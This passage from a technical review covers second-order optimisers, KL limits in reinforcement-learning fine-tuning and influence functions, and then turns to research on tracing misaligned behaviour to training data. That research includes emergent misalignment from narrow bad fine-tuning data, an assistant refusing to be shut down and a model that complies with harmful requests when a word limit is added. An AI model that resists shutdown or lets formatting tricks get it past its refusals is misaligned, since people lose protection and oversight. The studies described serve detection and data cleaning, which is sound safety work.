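| Gauss-Newton within each layer | 78 | 120 million |
| SOAP | 292 | 240 million |

SOAP needed 5.4 times as many steps as full Gauss-Newton, and Muon needed 16 times as many. Muon used batches of 40 million tokens because larger ones barely helped it further. Gauss-Newton needed 1.4 times as many steps when it ignored interactions between layers, so it kept most of its benefit under this simplification, which K-FAC also makes. Adding the higher-order terms of the loss made little difference.

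Gauss-Newton reduces the number of training steps, but not the data or computation needed. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, it performed about as well as SOAP. On a fixed budget of 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 with batches of 120 million tokens, while AdamW stayed above 4.4 at that batch size. However, AdamW reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens. Each Gauss-Newton step also requires a lot of computation. At the settings for the 150-million-parameter model, a step on 240 million tokens contains about 1,800 smaller Muon steps, and the implementation runs about 1.5 times slower than standard training. Abreu and colleagues present the method as a way to find the limits of second-order methods, not as a practical optimiser.

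The methods that need less computation also work at much larger scale. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers at NVIDIA on models of up to 72 billion parameters and training runs of up to 3 trillion tokens. SOAP and Muon reached lower losses than AdamW, and the advantage grew with batch size. A modified SOAP slightly outperformed Muon. The standard implementation of SOAP recomputes its eigenvectors only about every ten steps and leaves out the current gradient. This caused spikes in the loss at 621 million parameters and made training diverge at 8 billion. Recomputing at every step with the current gradient removed the problem. The geometry offers a plausible explanation, because a matrix estimated at earlier weights can be a poor guide to the next step when curvature changes quickly.

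According to *On MUON optimization* (2026), every one of the most capable language models whose optimiser is publicly known was trained with AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and the Muon family is over-represented. None of these optimisers computes the true natural gradient.

### KL limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces actions or text and receives a score (the reward) instead of correct labels. Because the model generates its own training data, one bad update can also spoil the data for later updates. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) therefore maximises a local estimate of the reward while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new model below a limit. Approximating the reward to first order and the KL divergence to second order gives exactly the problem at the start of this section, so TRPO's step follows the natural gradient.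 TRPO then checks the real KL divergence and shortens the step if necessary, because the approximation can be too low. For the coin at p = 0.99, the approximation gives 0.01 nats for a step towards p = 0.5 whose real KL divergence, by TRPO's measure, is 0.017 nats.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a simpler successor. Its common form removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage, such as 20%, in a single round of updates. This discourages large changes in the distribution but doesn't strictly limit the KL divergence.

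To limit how far the model changes, fine-tuning from human feedback usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the model as it was before this stage of training. For a small first step, maximising this objective gives the update F⁻¹∇R/β, where F is the Fisher information matrix and ∇R is the gradient of the reward. This is a natural-gradient step with learning rate 1/β. In practice, developers take many steps with an optimiser such as Adam, so the penalty still shapes the objective, but the individual steps are not natural-gradient steps.

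Limiting the size of each training step still allows a large total change. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats corresponds to a Fisher-Rao distance of about 0.14, and two distributions with no outcomes in common are π apart, the maximum distance. About 22 such steps in a consistent direction could therefore take a model's distribution for one prompt to another that shares no outcomes with it. A penalty on divergence from the original model discourages this drift.

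Neither safeguard guarantees that behaviour stays the same on every prompt, because both average over the training prompts. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request with probability 0.999 before training and complies with probability 0.999 afterwards. The KL divergence on such a prompt is 6.9 nats. If one training prompt in 1,000 is of this kind, the change adds only 0.007 nats to the average.

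The natural gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's outputs on the training prompts, so changes on other prompts are not counted. Suppose an update moves the log-odds of complying by 0.1 on the training prompts, through an internal feature that is weakly active on them. If the probability of complying starts at 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.00125 nats. On a new prompt where the feature is 50 times as active, the same update could move the log-odds by 5 and raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.993. Showing that a fine-tuned model is still safe on such prompts therefore requires testing it on them.

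### Does preconditioning change what a network learns?

Natural gradient is a sound account of how far and in which direction to move from the current weights, but it does not describe the behaviour that training produces. It could still influence that behaviour, because it preconditions the gradient (multiplies it by a matrix), which can lead training to a different solution.

For example, a model might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. If its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 5, many pairs of weights fit it perfectly. For squared error, the Fisher information matrix F is the average of x xᵀ over the inputs used to compute it.

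| Method | Final weights | Prediction for inputs (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Equal-sized steps in each weight, similar to Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Natural gradient, F from the training example, with damping | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Natural gradient, F from a wider set of inputs* | (2.5, 1.25) | 2.5 |

*Uncorrelated inputs whose average squares are 1 and 4.

All four solutions have zero training loss but can disagree on a new input. Natural gradient with F estimated from the training example reaches the same solution as gradient descent, so using the Fisher matrix does not by itself select a different one. The choice of inputs for estimating F can matter as much as whether F is used at all.

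Optimizers also reach different solutions in experiments on real networks. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with AdamW or plain gradient descent from the same starting weights, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. The networks had only one or two layers, and Pascanu and colleagues present the results as illustrations of their argument.

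It is less clear whether preconditioning improves performance on new data. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature from successive gradients. With extensive training, the quasi-Newton method reached lower training losses but did worse on test data. In a 2020 analysis described by Pascanu and colleagues, Amari and co-authors argued that preconditioning should help when labels are noisy and hurt when they are clean.

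Khona and colleagues' benchmark results for large language models show no consistent pattern. Compared with AdamW, Muon raised a 72-billion-parameter model's average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 and lowered its average mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8, but Muon used batches twice as large. In a 30-billion-parameter model with equal batches, coding was unchanged at 62.2 and mathematics rose from 79.7 to 82.5. Muon also reached a lower training loss, so it is unclear from these scores whether it found a different kind of solution or simply trained the model better. The benchmarks did not test refusals or misalignment.

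## How accurately do influence functions trace behaviour to training data?

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Frank Hampel introduced them to statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Removing an example and retraining the model would measure its effect directly, but repeating this for every document in a language model's training data would take far too much compute.

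### The influence formula

Training minimises J, the average loss over N examples. Suppose one example, whose loss is L, gets extra weight ε. Training then minimises J + εL, and at the minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(θ) = 0

If ε changes, the network's weights θ must change too, so that this equation still holds. Differentiating it with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇L = 0, where H is the Hessian of J. The weights therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L. A quantity f that depends on the weights, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, changes at the rate

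influence = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

The training gradient ∇L describes how the example pushes on the weights, and the query gradient ∇f describes which changes in the weights affect the behaviour. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a change in the weights, which is large in directions that the training data barely constrain. Removing the example changes ε from 0 to −1/N, so the predicted change in f is the influence times −1/N.

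To save computation, Grosse and colleagues first multiply the inverse matrix by ∇f, once for each query, and then multiply the result by the gradient of each candidate training example.

In a neural network, H may have no inverse, and it can have negative eigenvalues if training stopped early. Researchers therefore usually replace it with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which for a language model's softmax output is the damped Fisher matrix F + λI. The vector −(F + λI)⁻¹∇L is then a damped natural-gradient step on the training example, and influence is the rate at which f changes along it.

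### Removing one example and removing many

Estimating a mean shows where the formula is accurate and where it is not. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and its loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², so the best θ is the mean of the data. With five points at 0 and five at 4, θ is 2 and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for each 4 is 2 − 4 = −2, so each 4 has an influence of 2 on θ, and removing one should change the mean by −2/10 = −0.2. The true change is about −0.22, because the mean of the remaining nine points is 16/9.

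Influence functions add the effects of individual points, so they predict that removing all five 4s will change the mean by −1. The mean actually falls from 2 to 0, a change of −2. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset of ten points, but removing five of them halves the curvature, so the same total gradient moves θ twice as far.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) analyses a correction that recomputes the Hessian without the removed points. It gives exactly −2 here and is exact for any quadratic loss, but it requires a new inverse for every group. Koh and colleagues also tested the uncorrected formula on logistic regression, using 1,700 groups from each of five datasets. The groups contained 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and most consisted of similar points. The predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes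 by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The team also constructed cases where these patterns fail, so good rankings depend on the data.

This error matters for language models because thousands of documents can teach the same fact or habit. Each document may then have little influence on its own, even if removing all of them would change the model greatly.

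### Which assumptions do neural networks break?

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the minimum is unique and that the change in the data is small. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the first two conditions. Developers usually stop training neural networks before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss of a large network has many minima.

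Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each departure matters. In each experiment they deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. Three causes accounted for most of the mismatch:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from the one where the influence calculation starts.
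- Damping keeps the weights close to their trained values, which ordinary retraining does not do.
- If the original training stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.

For most networks, the errors from treating the response as linear and from approximating the inverse were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different, more local question. They call its answer the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and asks how the weights would change if one example gained or lost weight while the network's other predictions stayed close to what they were. With a cross-entropy loss, the new weights minimise

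average KL(old ‖ new) + εL + ½λ × (squared distance from the old weights)

where "old" and "new" are the network's output distributions on the training inputs before and after the change. For a small step d, the average KL divergence is ½ dᵀF d. Setting the gradient to zero then gives d = −ε(F + λI)⁻¹∇L, the damped influence formula. The Fisher matrix appears here because the objective penalises changes in the outputs, whether or not training has converged. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the formula is the exact influence for this objective.

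The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and three measurements of the change in test loss after deleting one training example. Bae and colleagues trained the networks on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Local question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
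| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 examples, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is hard to distinguish from zero. The retraining columns therefore provide little evidence that influence estimates match the results of retraining, but the estimates clearly agree with the answers to the local question.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents this reformulation as a remedy. The reformulation makes the calculation well defined, but whether a model would have learned a behaviour without certain documents is still a question about retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect the local version to miss important parts of training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a reorganisation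 of the model's internal representations.

### Randomness between training runs

Some of the mismatch with retraining may come from noise in the retraining. Two runs on the same data produce different models because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. Suppose the loss on a test question varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one document raises the average loss by 0.0001. Measuring that increase with a standard error of half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it.

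In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that predicting the effect of removing one example is "not broken, just noisy". They propose predicting how a removal changes the whole distribution of models that training might produce. An example can change this distribution without much effect on the average. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

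Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify the formula without assuming a unique minimum. They compare it with unrolled differentiation, which takes more computation because it follows a training run step by step to track how giving one example slightly less weight would change the network. They prove that if training converges to a local minimum with suitably shrinking steps, the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence formula, except for movement in directions where the Hessian is zero. In a test on data about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training. The proof requires further conditions, and because it assumes convergence, it offers less support for using the formula on a language model whose training stopped early.

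Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, test attribution methods against a standard suited to finished models. They continue training the model with and without an example, take the difference to cancel the effect of the extra training, and average over random orderings of the data. Influence functions matched this standard fairly steadily as the extra training went on. Simple products of gradients matched it better at their best than influence functions ever did, but became less accurate with more training. The inverse curvature matrix, which influence functions use, therefore does not always improve an estimate.

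### From small networks to language models

Grosse and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most experiments, they searched at least 10 million 512-token passages, a small part of the training data.

One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, but their subjects included Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a computer called Hal is sorry that the crew cannot stay with it. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues saw similar shifts from shared words to shared themes in larger models for queries about mathematics, programming and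 other languages.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, influence was concentrated, with the top 1% of passages accounting for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. None of the passages found for eight queries reached that level, so the replies still seem to draw on many passages.

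Word order mattered more than Grosse and colleagues expected. A passage had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. Influence fell to almost zero when the order was reversed.

Grosse and colleagues did not check these results by retraining. They instead tested how well EK-FAC answers the local question, and only in small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. Their examples also omit most passages whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, so the published examples may look more sensible than the raw ranking. They used pretrained models for the calculations, but many of the replies came from a larger, fine-tuned model. The calculations can show where the material for such replies came from, but not why the fine-tuned model chose one reply over another.

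Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of 20 harmful examples and varying numbers of harmless ones. They then gave each method a harmful response and checked whether the training example it ranked highest was also harmful.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the influence methods were right 82.5% to 95% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, their accuracy was 0.1% to 7.3% for Llama 2 and 10% to 21.2% for Mistral. A random choice would be right 8% of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, without using gradients, was at least 96% accurate.

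Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the mixture with 230 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to 90.48%, whereas harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. The harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group, so the influence methods missed a cause. The study's other tests measured whether the top-ranked example shared the query's category or trigger phrase, which favours representation similarity because such texts are similar.

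Li and colleagues attribute their result to errors in approximating the inverse matrix, uncertain convergence, and using weight changes as a proxy for changes in behaviour. The first may explain much of the result. They did not test EK-FAC, and LiSSA, the iterative method they used, was often exactly as accurate as plain gradient products. Heavy damping would have this effect, because it makes the inverse matrix nearly proportional to the identity. Stopping LiSSA early adds damping, a finding that Bae and colleagues credit to Vicol and co-authors (2022).

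### A test with known training data

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which they knew which training sentences had a particular property. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection with those sentences removed. If only the full model learned the property, they tested whether influence functions could identify the removed sentences.

The properties were four grammatical rules and a set of facts about the world. For grammar, each query was a pair of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. For facts, a model had to rank the right answer above the alternatives in all three phrasings of a question. The study kept only queries that the full model passed and the filtered model failed.

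The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each query, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked about five million sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which should isolate the property from other features of the sentence. The table compares the best influence method, on the largest models, with BM25, a standard keyword search, by the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

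| Property | Correct example | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
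| Facts, from Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

Keyword search probably did so well on reflexive pronouns because the two sentences differ only in the pronoun. Subtracting their scores leaves a search for sentences containing "himself", which is close to the definition of the property. The result shows that a method with no access to the model can score perfectly on this kind of test.

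The scores for facts need more careful interpretation. For facts with enough support in the text, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the Wikipedia model, so the retrieval test covered just 52 and 261 facts. The scores are also somewhat too low, because a retrieved sentence counted as correct only if it mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, even though the filter had also removed some sentences that mentioned only one.

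Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself" because both link "boy" to a masculine pronoun. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for facts contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Some were fragments such as a place name and a date, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to scaling every gradient to the same length.

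K-FAC found the most relevant sentences overall. It came first on all four grammatical rules, but TrackStar, which uses a different curvature approximation, did slightly better on facts. Comparing gradients without a curvature matrix was consistently the worst method. This is fairly direct evidence that a Fisher-type matrix helps to find relevant training data, though it doesn't make the results reliable.

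In ordinary use, people don't have a matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for quantifiers, questions and facts, but was not enough for reflexives or words that need a negative. The study used one training run for each setting, and its largest models are very small by current standards.

### Does changing the influential examples change the model?

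The test by Sindlinger and colleagues shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not that each mattered more than the other sentences in the top ten. A low score could therefore mean that the method found real influences of another kind. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility by retraining.

They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it, took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained (about 2.5% of the text), and trained new models without them. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy on new sentence pairs fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median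 of about 12.

Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 sentences that directly contained the phenomenon, in the five cases where there were enough of them. The retrained models started from the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order, which reduces the noise that makes single removals hard to measure. The largest losses were generally for phenomena that the models had learned poorly in the first place.

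The evidence from fine-tuning larger models is weaker. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. They selected 2.5% of the data for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then deleted those examples or doubled their weight. The effects were small and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

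Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. Replacing them with refusals made the models decline more often, and replacing them with answers made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples. The influence scores therefore identified useful examples to rewrite, although they failed to predict the effect of changing an example's weight, which is their intended purpose. Luo and colleagues saw the same contrast for refusals of unsafe requests.

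Dai and colleagues removed a similar share of the data and found a consistent effect. Their models learned grammar from scratch, whereas Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models that may already have been able to decline a question. That ability could make the fine-tuning examples easier to replace, but neither study tests this explanation.

### Bayesian influence functions

Another way to estimate influence avoids the inverse matrix altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from the trained weights and take many small gradient steps with random noise added. A penalty keeps the weights near their starting point. This produces a large sample of slightly different models, and the estimate is

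influence = −covariance of L and f across the sampled models

For example, f could be the loss on a query. If the sampled models that do badly on a training passage also tend to do badly on the query, the covariance is positive, so more weight on the passage should lower the query's loss. The calculation needs no inverse, so it works even if some directions in weight space leave the outputs unchanged.

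For the mean of ten points, sampling θ with probability proportional to exp(−total loss), with no penalty, gives a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 0.1. The covariance between θ and the loss on one of the 4s is −0.2, so the method predicts that removing the point changes the mean by −0.2, as the classical formula does. Avoiding the inverse does not fix the error for large groups, because covariances add up and the predicted change for removing all five 4s is again −1 instead of −2.

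Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC by retraining image classifiers of about 2 million parameters on many random subsets of the data. They then measured how well each method's predicted losses on test images correlated with the actual losses. The two methods did about equally well, and both beat plain gradient comparison. In a fine-tuning test on a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from language models. The results can also depend on the amount of noise and the strength of the penalty, and there is no settled way to choose either.

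EK-FAC was about five times faster on the small image classifiers. On the largest of a series of language models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster for 18 queries and 400 training passages, because it skips the slow step of fitting the curvature matrix. With many more queries, EK-FAC becomes the better choice, because it can fit the matrix once and reuse it for every query. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so the large-scale comparison covers speed and memory but not accuracy.

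## Can influence functions find the data behind misaligned behaviour?

Emergent misalignment is a demanding test of influence functions. It occurs when a language model fine-tuned on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and co-authors described it in 2025, and other teams have since reproduced it in several model families. Fine-tuning on harmless versions of the same datasets doesn't have this effect, so the extra training alone can't explain it.

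The fine-tuning sets contain only a few thousand examples, so researchers can rank all of them by influence, remove some and retrain the model many times, which isn't feasible with pretraining data. Most of the test questions cover different subjects from the training data, so a method can't succeed just by matching keywords.

Experiments of this kind could support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that high-ranked examples cause more misalignment than random ones. A stronger claim, which anyone cleaning a dataset needs to be true, is that removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduces the behaviour. The strongest is that those examples are the cause, so the model would have behaved well without them. Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, which use influence functions to study harmful outputs, make a claim of this last kind when they write of "pinpointing these causal drivers"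 in the training data.

### Ranking bad advice

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, on subjects including boredom, gender roles and household emergencies. Another model acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment, with scores below 3 counted as misaligned. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, whereas the judge had rated more than 95% of the original model's answers as aligned.

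The team needed a single measure of misalignment to calculate influence, so they weighted the gradient of each answer by its score minus the average score for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers then count in opposite directions, and features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel. They used EK-FAC for the curvature. They trained 12 models on each filtered dataset, with different random initialisations and data orders. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses.

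| 20% of examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence ranking is clearly better than chance at identifying data that leads to misalignment. The team split the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. The top group produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth of the data did, and the bottom group produced one about 20 points lower. The rate trended downward across the whole range, though it did not fall at every step. The team used the same questions to compute influence and measure misalignment, but a ranking based on half the questions worked about as well.

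The ranking did poorly as a way to clean the data. With 1,180 examples removed, the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The bad examples are highly redundant. Training on a random 5% of them, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. Influence functions can't represent this redundancy because they add up the effects of small changes. Removing a random 20% had almost no effect, so the average influence of an example must be close to zero. Adding up these influences would lead us to predict that deleting the whole dataset changes little, when in fact it would prevent the misalignment entirely.

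Low-ranked examples are not safe to keep either. Training on a low-ranked 5% of the data still gave a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with up to 60% for a high-ranked 5%. Only the bottom 1% seemed nearly harmless, even when the team repeated those examples to keep the amount of training constant. The ranking also partly reflects how strongly an example teaches bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential 20% gave misaligned answers to career questions slightly less than 80% of the time, down from about 95%.

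It is unclear what makes an example influential. One of the ten most influential examples advises a person with a career gap to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the ten least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Examples that a language model rated as clearly wrong or overconfident tended to be more influential, but the correlation was only moderate. Selecting data by these ratings also changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

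The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a dataset of bad advice about cars, and some were negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own scores, so a list of harmful examples compiled with one model may not work well for another.

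### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

An influence query usually starts from the loss on a particular answer, which can favour training examples that share its wording or subject. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with a direction v in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Let a be the activation at one layer for a test example. The strength of the trait is then the dot product v·a, and its influence formula is

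influence = −∇(v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

This is the usual formula with v·a as the behaviour to be traced, and they use EK-FAC for H.

The formula also leads to much cheaper methods. Replacing H with the identity matrix gives

−vᵀ J₁J₂ᵀ ∇ₐL

where J₁ and J₂ are the derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights on the test example and the training example, and ∇ₐL is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Replacing J₁J₂ᵀ with the identity as well leaves −v·∇ₐL. This measures whether the activation would have to move along v to make the training answer more likely.

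The Projection Difference method estimates that movement by comparing the activation for the training answer with the activation for the model's own answer to the same prompt. Vector Filter uses only the training answer's activation. Suppose a training answer scores 3 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 2.5, while for another prompt the scores are 2 and 0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, but Projection Difference ranks the second higher because training on it would change the model more.

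| Method | Score for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Formula above, with the loss on an answer in place of v·a | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Formula above | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | v·a for the training answer minus v·a for the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | v·a for the training answer | 57 seconds |

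Vector Filter is 20 times faster than an influence function, and the times for the two gradient-based methods don't include fitting the curvature matrix.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait, and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% often made a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, they report that the score rose from about 1 to about 10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

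For the "evil" trait in Qwen, the low-compute projections did better than influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the training text is close to the test questions. On the mathematics problems, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions. This fits the derivation, because a wrong mathematics answer contains nothing that looks evil, and the matrix J₁J₂ᵀ, which the projections discard, links training on one kind of text to activations on another. In Llama, however, the methods based on a trait direction, including the projections, generally did better than influence functions.

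Another experiment used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic, to fine-tune a version of Qwen2 that had not been trained for chat. Training on the whole collection raised the model's score for conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same ability score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Some of that difference may come from using less data, because the "evil" score generally rose with the amount of training.

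### A harmful behaviour from ordinary training

In both of these studies of emergent misalignment, researchers had chosen the bad data themselves. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examines a fault that arose by accident. OLMo 2 7B went through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to favour the accepted one over the rejected one. Afterwards, it complied with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a false message about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit. Before preference training, it refused both versions.

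Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that showed this change. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the old response from that for the new one, then averaged the results into a direction, or probe. They did the same subtraction for the accepted and rejected responses in every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused.

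Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 prompts from real users. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78% but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Twenty language models had written the responses. Dropping every pair that involved the four most suspect models reduced harmful responses by 84%. This probably removed far more data, since about 37% of the pairs would involve at least one of those four if all 20 models had contributed equally.

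When Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs, the probe outperformed both a language-model judge and LESS, a gradient-based method, but the judge and LESS did better for the smallest removals. Ranking the data cost about $30 with the probe (once built), $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. LESS scales gradients as the Adam optimiser does rather than using EK-FAC, so the result doesn't show how well a better curvature estimate would have worked.

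### What does the curvature matrix add?

Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of the curvature matrix. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use EK-FAC, and the projections drop the gradients with respect to the weights as well as the curvature matrix. Paulo and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they also ranked the bad advice by the cosine similarity between gradients, which uses no curvature matrix. EK-FAC was only slightly better across the three advice datasets. The team used cosine similarity, which takes less compute, for models from the Qwen and Llama families. In every model, removing the most influential 20% of the data left less misalignment than removing the least influential 20%.

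A curvature matrix may be more useful for some tasks than others. Sindlinger and colleagues traced grammar and facts with three methods that treat curvature differently, and the share and kind of relevant examples depended partly on the method.

EK-FAC looks worse when compared with methods that use the text or the activations. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to choose half of the data to remove, then retrained the model. Their activation method compares how fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on a training example with how it shifts them on prompts that elicit the behaviour. Their probe is a linear classifier trained on artificial examples of the behaviour.

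| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is only about one standard error, which is almost no evidence that filtering with EK-FAC helped. The judge's task was fairly easy, since the bad examples were all about finance and the others were general conversations.

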